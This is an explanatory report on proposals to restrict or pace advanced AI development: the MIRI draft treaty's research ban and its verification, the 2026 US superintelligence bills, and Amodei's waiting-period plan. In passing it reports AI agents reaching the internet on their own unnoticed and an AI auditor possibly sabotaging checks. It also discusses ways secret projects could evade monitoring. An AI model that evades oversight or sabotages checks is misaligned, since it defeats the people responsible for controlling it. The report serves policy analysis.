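Many scientists thought the 2025 definition was far too broad. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, said it was written "in such a way that it bans all virology research", according to Briefly's *Trump freezes 'gain of function' pathogen research*. That is an exaggeration, because the definition covers only research that could also cause serious social harm, but the suspended tuberculosis grants show why she was worried. The American Society for Microbiology led a July 2025 letter whose signers argued that the suspensions were holding back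 treatments and diagnostic tests, and that existing rules already required close review of the work.

Infectious disease and biosafety experts raised similar objections to the 2026 policy, warning in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Supporters reply that a list covers only the dangers somebody has already thought of. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praised the case-by-case review of grey areas because no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do. The 2014 pause, for example, would not have covered a project to make Ebola spread through the air, because Ebola wasn't one of the named viruses. Mirror organisms don't exist yet, so a list of known germs couldn't include them either.

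The reply is a good argument for reviewing a wide range of projects, but a much weaker one for suspending them all while officials work out how to review them. The MERS researchers waited about two months for their exemptions in 2014. About a year after NIH began suspending grants under the 2025 order, the affected scientists were still waiting for a review body to be set up.

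## A draft treaty's ban on some AI research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft treaty defines the AI research that member countries would have to monitor or forbid, and Article IX sets out how they would check that nobody is doing it in secret. Regulators would have to make predictions about AI research similar to those officials make when they review virus experiments. Those officials at least know which virus the scientist plans to modify, whereas much AI research consists of code and mathematics.

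Scher and colleagues included these articles reluctantly, because they think limits on chips and training can't work for long without them. MIRI explains in its summary of the draft that better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI.

### How better methods erode a chip limit

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given AI capability threefold each year. To hold AI capabilities steady, a treaty would have to cut its limits at the same rate. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster would shrink to 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two. Using natural logarithms (ln), it would reach a single chip after:

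ln 16 ÷ ln 3 = 2.77 ÷ 1.10 = 2.5 years

A year later the limit would be a third of an H100, about the capacity of one RTX 4090 gaming card. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

Progress may be much faster than that. Barnett gives a range of threefold to 60-fold a year. The upper figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen. Its median estimate was 16-fold. The author expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between twofold and 200-fold.

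| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit after one year | Time until the limit is one H100 | Time until it is one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 H100s | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 H100s | 11 months | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 0.27 H100s | 8 months | 11 months |

Most other estimates are near the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly threefold or fourfold a year, from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a team of academics. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks MIRI's analysis overestimates the rate. One reason it might is that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests such an analysis uses to measure ability.

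MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports in a *Linkpost* about its paper *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help larger training runs more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that halves the computation needed for a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. If real progress works this way, somebody with 16 chips gains less from it than a company with 100,000, and the draft's limits would last longer than the table suggests.

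The computation needed can also fall in sudden jumps, which an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it 7.2-fold by itself, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Governments could plan for a steady decline, but a jump like that might come without warning. A different approach to AI might need far less computing than today's, which would make the treaty's limits nearly useless. Scher and colleagues think much more efficient methods exist, partly because people learn from much less data than AI models do.

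Some analysts with no connection to MIRI agree that controlling chips isn't enough. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. The paper proposes adding limits on training computation, restrictions on what people can ask models to do, and identity checks on cloud customers, but it doesn't propose restricting research. These measures might slow a rival that depends on other people's models and data centres, but they would do little about a better training method that works on a small private cluster.

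### The two published definitions

The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, published a version of the treaty in September 2025, two months before the paper by Scher and colleagues. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its writers were "not well-versed in international law". *Article VIII* of that version defined restricted research, and the November paper changed the definition considerably.

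| Subject | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable, or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing needed |
| Training across many sites | Any such method, and any method optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities or that aim to evade the training limits |
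| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification |
| Chips | Better manufacturing, and faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt if the work doesn't advance general abilities toward ASI levels |

The November version no longer restricts a lot of harmless work. Under the September version, an engineer who found a way to run a chatbot 2% more cheaply would have been doing restricted research, and so would a student who wrote a planning program with hand-made rules. Neither would normally be restricted under the November version. Its list mentions only training methods, so it apparently leaves out cheaper inference. But the draft's commentary on the article says the prohibition needs to cover advances in inference algorithms, and a regulator could probably add them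 because the list begins with the word "includes".

The ban's boundary also became harder to find. Engineers can measure whether a method saves 2%, but not how far it advances toward ASI, because nobody knows how far away ASI is. The November paper counts "scientific discovery" as a specific application, although an AI that made discoveries across the sciences would need many of the general abilities that worry its authors. The paper also still defines "methods used to create frontier models", a phrase that the September version relied on but the November version's Article VIII no longer uses.

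The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on who interprets its wording. The treaty's technical body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, that would answer researchers' questions and could change the definition of banned research. The September draft, *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, would let a majority of the Executive Council approve a change if its members failed to agree within 24 hours. The November draft would give each council member a veto. The director-general's 30-day emergency powers would also cover the definition.

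### Four projects under the November text

A hospital could legally develop a model that finds tumours in scans, because Article VIII explicitly encourages research on medical diagnostics. If the training needs more than 10²² FLOP, inspectors still have to approve it under the separate training rules.

The case is harder if the hospital's team invents a way to learn from very few labelled scans and the method works just as well on text. The exemption doesn't cover work that advances general abilities, so the regulator would have to judge the method separately from the hospital's purpose. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation, and a regulator applying the draft treaty at the time might well have classed that work as an application.

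A cheaper general training method is closer to the ban's main target. A method that cut the computing needed sevenfold would surely count as "dramatically" cheaper, but one that made training 6% more efficient apparently wouldn't. Yet 20 improvements of 6% would together make training about 3.2 times as efficient (1.06²⁰), which is more than a year of progress at the threefold rate. If the regulator judges each improvement by itself, much progress can continue legally. If it adds them together, almost any improvement counts and the definition is nearly as broad as in September. The commentary favours the strict reading, since it would cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train".

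Both versions of the treaty would restrict a more efficient AI chip, partly because a data centre full of them is easier to hide, and neither sets a minimum improvement. The regulator would mainly have to decide what counts as an AI chip. The draft's definition includes graphics processors and neural processing units, which phone makers already use in their products, so a company that wanted to improve a phone's battery life might need permission. The company could argue that Article VIII covers only research that materially advances toward ASI or undermines verification. It would probably win, but the text is unclear.

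Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained model produces its answers, usually to make AI safer. Neither version lists it, so a study of how an existing model stores facts would presumably be legal. But if the study showed that a third of the model's parameters did nothing, developers could use the result to train smaller and cheaper models. The researcher could ask for a ruling beforehand, but the right ruling depends on what she finds. The draft lets the technical body make exceptions to the training limits for "safety evaluations", but Article VIII has no exemption for safety research.

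### Controlled and prohibited research

The Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it. They would have to forbid "prohibited" research and prevent anyone from doing it. The draft has no criteria for sorting projects, so a project to make a chip 5% more efficient could fall into either class.

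The treaty would also bar member countries from helping with prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying chips for it. Scher and colleagues included this to avoid a gap when, for example, a company in one country employs someone in another who operates chips in a third. In the United States, the bans on teaching and publishing would be the hardest parts to defend in court, judging by the cases about bomb designs and encryption.

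Each country would set its own penalties, which would have to be strong enough to deter people. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest governments could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. Countries would also need a secure way for people to report prohibited methods they discover by accident. It isn't clear whether reporting a method would protect the researcher from a penalty.

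Most researchers would probably obey the ban without being watched. Scher and colleagues expect that most want to keep their jobs and stay within the law. They suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain experiments, such as cloning DNA containing toxin genes.

Aaron Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a legal ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% of the effort, the 2.5 years in the earlier calculation would become 25 years, and the eight months would become nearly seven years. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first. Even so, an imperfectly enforced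 ban could delay progress considerably.

### The list of approved techniques

An inspector looking for forbidden research has to recognise that something new is dangerous. The November paper adds an easier check, the "AI Technique Whitelist". Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on this list, so inspectors would compare the code with the list and refuse any method that wasn't on it. The technical body would maintain the list, subject to the council's veto.

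This review would make secret research less useful. If a hidden laboratory with eight chips discovered a much better training method, it would want to use the method on a large cluster. But most large clusters would be in monitored facilities, where using an unlisted method would expose the laboratory. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable. The review can't stop the laboratory from using its discovery on other hidden chips, and the list doesn't apply to smaller training runs, where many new ideas begin.

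The list would be hard to write at the right level of detail. The draft's definition of AI methods includes model designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data. If the list allowed "data filtering", a developer could greatly improve a model with better filters and still comply. If it named particular filters, a hospital might need permission each time it wanted to clean its scans differently. The technical body could reduce this burden by approving small changes in advance, as the draft allows for changes during a run. Scher warns that improvements to training data could be hard to detect in any case.

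### How many people would need watching

Scher and colleagues think verification is possible partly because few people can advance the best AI models. They give estimates for several groups:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
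| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

For the second group, they counted 2,708 people credited on six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and raised the figure to 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. For the first group, they cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model.

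Scher's overall estimate in 2026 is tens of thousands of people. Inspectors could manage that number. For example, 250 teams could interview 50,000 people twice a year if each team held 400 interviews a year. But students can become capable researchers within a few years, so officials would have to keep adding names. An unconventional approach to AI might also come from someone who never worked at a large company.

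### Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers

Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work on something close to it. The researcher's own government could watch the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials could also monitor where these people work, since several leading scientists leaving their jobs at once might indicate a secret project.

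Auditors could work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories that now only sell access to existing models. The September draft, Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, assigned this job to auditors from an international body. The November draft gives it to the United States and China instead, a change that probably makes the findings more convincing to those two governments and less so to everyone else.

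Researchers who lose their careers because of the treaty might be tempted to join a secret project. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Paying a few thousand AI researchers to do something else would cost little compared with the rest of the treaty.

Article X protects whistleblowers, including employees, suppliers and officials. Their employers couldn't enforce secrecy agreements against them, and member countries would offer them and their families asylum. Governments could also pay them, although Scher and colleagues note that this might look like paying citizens to betray their country. In his later paper, Scher favours strong incentives and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the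 penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

That paper lists 28 possible measures. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking the use of declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. They range from periodic statements signed by employees to sting operations and lie detectors, which Scher admits scientists haven't shown to be reliable. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be best at finding secret projects. For known organisations he prefers automated checks, such as an AI that reads all their code and reports only possible violations. Inspectors would have to be sure that nobody could trick this AI and that it wouldn't sabotage the checks.

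### Secret state projects

In his 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He described the methods as a "kitchen sink approach". His main worry was that the United States and China might each keep some chips back and recruit some of their top scientists for a secret project.

Small experiments are nearly impossible to detect. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the amount that the treaty would let people keep without registering. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

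A secret laboratory would still have trouble knowing which of its ideas worked. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements help mainly in large training runs. Testing ideas at that scale takes more chips, which makes the laboratory easier to find. The research ban and the chip limits therefore reinforce each other, but a government with several thousand hidden chips could get around both.

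Barnett adds that governments unwilling to open their military data centres may also refuse access to classified research. Other countries then couldn't tell a secret AI programme from ordinary military secrets. Researchers could also move to countries that don't cooperate. But he thinks a government would struggle to recruit many top researchers unnoticed. Scher and colleagues similarly expect intelligence agencies to detect large projects, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI undetected.

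### Safety research and other useful work

A research ban could slow the safety work that the treaty is supposed to allow time for. Some problems may appear only in more capable models, and safety researchers can't study models that nobody is allowed to train. They might also avoid permitted projects if a useful result could put them in violation of the ban.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, would rather slow AI research than stop it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. A gradual approach would give safety researchers better models to study. It would also require someone to judge, at each step, whether the next model was safe to build.

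Scher and colleagues don't trust anyone to make that judgement yet. They reply that alignment may take decades to solve, and that governments could end a long halt early if it turned out to be easier. But one condition they suggest for ending the halt is an alignment field with years of proven success, so the lack of a clear exemption for safety research in Article VIII is a serious omission. Governments could add one, but they would then have to stop people from relabelling capability research as safety research.

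The authors hope the ban will cause "negligible collateral damage" outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. Their exemptions would probably protect most hospitals and factories that apply existing methods. Researchers who develop new methods would be less protected, because a better way to predict how proteins fold or how robots move can turn out to be useful for general AI. Scher proposes that researchers at high-risk organisations register their plans in advance, and acknowledges that predicting the effects of research is "inherently difficult".

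### Abuse of power

Scher warns that officials could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government could use a list of researchers, software that monitors their work computers and a vague offence to silence a scientist who criticised it.

Scher and colleagues see a greater risk of authoritarian rule in uncontrolled AI development. They suggest keeping officials' powers narrow and making their use transparent. In a later paper, Scher adds that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants.

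Some of the safeguards conflict with verification. A researcher who knows about a secret government project is unlikely to mention it while an official from that government is in the room. If the official leaves, foreign interviewers can more easily pressure the researcher or ask about trade secrets. Whistleblower channels seem to offer the best balance, because they intrude on very few people and can expose violations by governments as well as companies.

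### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and employment records are useful only while people do most of the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems didn't obviously seem able to advance the field much by themselves. Less than a year later, staff at the major Western AI companies signed a statement saying that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that the signers included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

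This is a particular problem for the treaty because the treaty would let people keep running existing models. If those models can do AI research, a secret project would need chips and a copy of a model, but it would not need famous scientists, whose absence might reveal the project. Some American proposals would require a waiting period for AI-assisted development, but a project that was violating a ban would not observe it.

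Scher suggests checking what people ask AI models and how the models answer, much as companies already check for attempts to make weapons. Inspectors could also allow chips to run only approved models. To keep new models from becoming good at AI research, a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of their training data and set a maximum score on tests of research skill. Models trained this way would presumably be worse at ordinary programming. The tests are also unreliable, because no one can currently prove that a model lacks an ability.

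Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But checks on how people use models work only on chips that inspectors have found, and running a model takes relatively few chips. Inspectors also cannot recall a capable open model once people have downloaded it, which is why Scher and colleagues want governments to stop before anyone trains an AI that can do this research.

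## US proposals of 2026 to stop or delay advanced AI development

Several American proposals of 2026 aim to stop or delay advanced AI development before AI systems can do most AI research themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want Congress to ban superintelligence and pause the training of large models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants companies to wait before they let a much stronger model help build the next one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on a limit to how well their models can predict text. None of these proposals is law, although Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a short waiting period.

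### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the bill as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The definition also covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

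The sponsors had described a broader ban three weeks earlier in a one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That version covered AI that could "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that somebody could easily modify to do so.

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the bill was announced. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as capable as humans at most tasks. If it did qualify, the wording in the bill's summary would have banned a product already on sale and required a new federal agency to supervise its destruction. Under the later wording, OpenAI could argue that Astra only matches people, or that it outperforms them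 in fewer than half of all domains.

The later wording is still ambiguous. The press release doesn't specify which humans to compare an AI with, and an AI could beat the average adult at law and medicine but lose to a good lawyer or doctor. The result also depends on how officials divide up the domains. A chatbot might pass the threshold on a list of 20 university subjects but not on a list of 20 jobs.

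An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), has a stricter definition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025.

| Version | Compared with humans | How widely | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Match or exceed | "Most domains or tasks" | Must also work autonomously and potentially be able to escape human control by changing itself |
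| Sponsors' summary, early September 2026 | Match or exceed | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Ability to disempower humanity is enough by itself |
| Sponsors' release, September 23, 2026 | Exceed | "Most domains" | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity is enough by itself |

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a model that is excellent at designing viruses but poor at everything else could count as superintelligence if it could destroy humanity. It wouldn't count under S. 2938, which also requires broad ability. The Sanders and Casar definition is newer and targets the danger better, but like the definition in the MIRI treaty, it relies on an ability that nobody can safely test.

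S. 2938 would require companies that develop systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. They couldn't deploy such a system without taking part, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't ban superintelligence, and because "deploy" means giving access to people outside the company, a participating developer could keep using an untested model internally, including for AI research.

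### The pause on large models

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version of the new bill would ban superintelligence and also pause work on "advanced" AI, which generally means a system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is ten times the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

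Developers can estimate a training run's operations before it starts, so this part of the bill would be much easier to apply than the ban. But the threshold goes out of date quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far less, as quoted in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The S. 2938 threshold would therefore not cover most of a leading company's models a year after the senators chose it.

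Under the House bill, the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year to keep covering equally capable models. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

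During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that hadn't already been released. People could presumably keep using released models as they are. The rule on fine-tuning seems stricter than the MIRI treaty's, since The Standard mentions no allowance for small adjustments. A hospital that downloaded a large open model and spent $50 adapting it to its own records would break the law.

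A strict rule has advantages because fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards or teach it new skills, but fine-tuning can also add safeguards. If a company discovered during the pause that its chatbot helped people make nerve gas, it apparently couldn't retrain the model to refuse, though it could filter the answers or take the chatbot offline. The department could order changes to dangerous systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, but it would first have to be established.

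The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Even a president who dislikes regulation would therefore have a reason to fill jobs at the department, since leaving them empty would prolong the pause. Setting up a review body can take a long time, as researchers whose virus projects NIH suspended in 2025 have found.

### AI that could help build superintelligence

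The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Casar said it would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". On a press call, he said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

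Casar's words "instead of" matter because AI can help develop new AI without replacing researchers. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but it doesn't yet replace Anthropic's researchers. A ban on AI that "could help" would cover almost any good programming assistant, including one that a bank uses for its payroll software. A ban on AI that can replace researchers entirely would be narrower, but might take effect only when companies were already very close to superintelligence.

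### Penalties, supporters and opponents

People who recklessly broke certain parts of the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The prison terms would apply to some company decision-makers and to individuals not backed by a company. Sanders and Casar compare these terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation, assets and intellectual property. The sponsors also promised a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

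In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. It would be fairly easy to prove against someone who starts a training run of 10²⁶ operations during the pause. It would be much harder to prove against a developer whose model turned out to be superintelligent, because the prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew this outcome was likely.

The sponsors argue that companies haven't kept their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each said they would pause or stop if their AI advanced beyond their ability to keep it safe. It also says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Some AI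 company employees support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Conservative critics agree that AI poses some danger but distrust the proposed remedy. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that a cabinet department that can decide which AI systems may proceed could become a political weapon. Others fear that the United States would fall behind, since the ban would apply only to Americans until other countries joined. The bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements and export controls against superintelligence. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", although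 Common Dreams thought he didn't know the word had a specific meaning.

The Senate bill is still in the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, and the House bill is still in the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Both will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants them to take up a pause and a ban on their first day. Even if they reintroduce and pass the bill, Trump could veto it.

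### Pacing instead of stopping

Many people inside the AI companies would rather slow down than stop. At the end of July 2026, employees of all the leading American developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the means to slow AI down but are not yet asking anyone to do so. More than 1,300 had signed by the time Institute for Progress analysts Fist and Khan examined the letter in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, where they favour preparing now through policies that would do little harm if the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

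Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for slower AI progress. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law. He thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

The law would apply only to companies at the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, these companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and let outside evaluators work inside them. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Regulators could block any release, internal use or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

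To block a training run, a regulator has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. The regulator could test the previous model, look at smaller trial runs and ask how much computation the company plans to use. Amodei also proposes that an agency set capability thresholds that companies could cross only with matching improvements in safety. He prefers these thresholds to limits on computation but doesn't specify values for them.

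His most specific idea is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which it calls an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

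### What counts as "much stronger"

Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". A law covering "much more capable" models would need a numerical threshold, and the obvious basis is a combined score from many tests. Anthropic uses a version of one such score, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Kaplan gives scores for three older models: 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 133 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

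Suppose the law required a wait after any gain of eight points over the company's previous model. The two newer models here gained three and seven points, so neither would have triggered a wait, even though the total gain was ten. A company could keep releasing small improvements and never have to wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, in which case the third model would have had to wait.

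Lawmakers would also have to decide which models to compare. If the wait applies only to models that beat the best in the industry, a company in second place can catch up without waiting. If each model is instead compared with its own developer's earlier models, a weak developer has to wait after a big improvement even if it raises no concerns.

Anthropic counts the waiting period from the end of training, but a model passes through many usable versions before then, and developers can save a copy of any of them. A strict rule would have to cover those copies too, or a company could use a nearly finished model before the wait began.

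### What counts as helping to build the next model

A researcher might ask a new model to fix a bug in the program that schedules training runs, suggest experiments, write practice problems for its successor, or grade the successor's answers during training. At the extreme, the model might design and train its successor alone. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and considers it too dangerous for any company to try.

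Anthropic's commitment covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", which clearly includes suggesting experiments. It is less clear whether it covers fixing the bug in the scheduling program, which is hardly research but does speed up training. If safety researchers use the same program, the company could also describe the repair as exempt safety work.

An inspector could avoid some of these arguments by checking access instead of purpose. Companies can record which model answered each request, who sent it and which code changed as a result. If only safety teams had access to the new model during the wait, an inspector could look for requests from anyone else. This check would still depend on who belongs to a safety team. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional people into alignment, security and related work, including leaders of its capabilities research.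 Some of them could presumably recognise a useful training idea from the model.

The wait wouldn't stop AI-assisted research, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If each had counted as much stronger, a wait of 60 to 90 days would have kept the July model out of capabilities research until about September or October. At least one successor was finished or nearly finished by then, so researchers would have worked one or two models behind the newest.

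A 14-day wait for each generation of models would have made little difference. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that Claude would reach a critical level six generations after self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, though the real delay would be shorter if companies did other necessary work while they waited.

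### What METR could measure at Anthropic

A regulator might instead try to limit how much AI speeds up research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this speedup at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, shared test results for unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions were still small. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. This is a problem for the bill's 10²⁵ threshold, because a company can speed up its progress in this way without growing its training runs any faster than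 before.

These figures are very uncertain. METR thought the true speed could be from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if the 80% share were exact, AI's contribution could range from about a quarter of the old speed (0.8 × 0.3) to 1.6 times it (0.8 × 2). With measurements this rough, a law that allowed AI to add, say, 50% to a company's speed would be unenforceable. The test scores also favour tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement.

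In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Company reports aren't enough either. METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic then removed from METR's own report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

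Publishing the methods would spread them, but keeping them secret means that the public has to trust the inspector. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies, to protect their intellectual property, haven't given their embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. He supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. A law could give inspectors a right to the data and require them to keep it secret, as bank supervisors must.

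### Regulatory capture, and the case that the plan is too weak

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking this. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said of the November plan that rules made for companies with large legal teams let established firms write the rules and "close the club". He also called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei, who writes at length about aligning AI, does not discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off.

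The simplest form of the charge is weak, because small companies would be exempt until they reached the frontier. The waiting period could hurt the leader most, since its models are the most likely to count as much stronger. The capability thresholds carry a greater risk. If officials rely on the leading companies to tell them which abilities are dangerous and which safeguards are adequate, those companies could get a standard that their own models meet.

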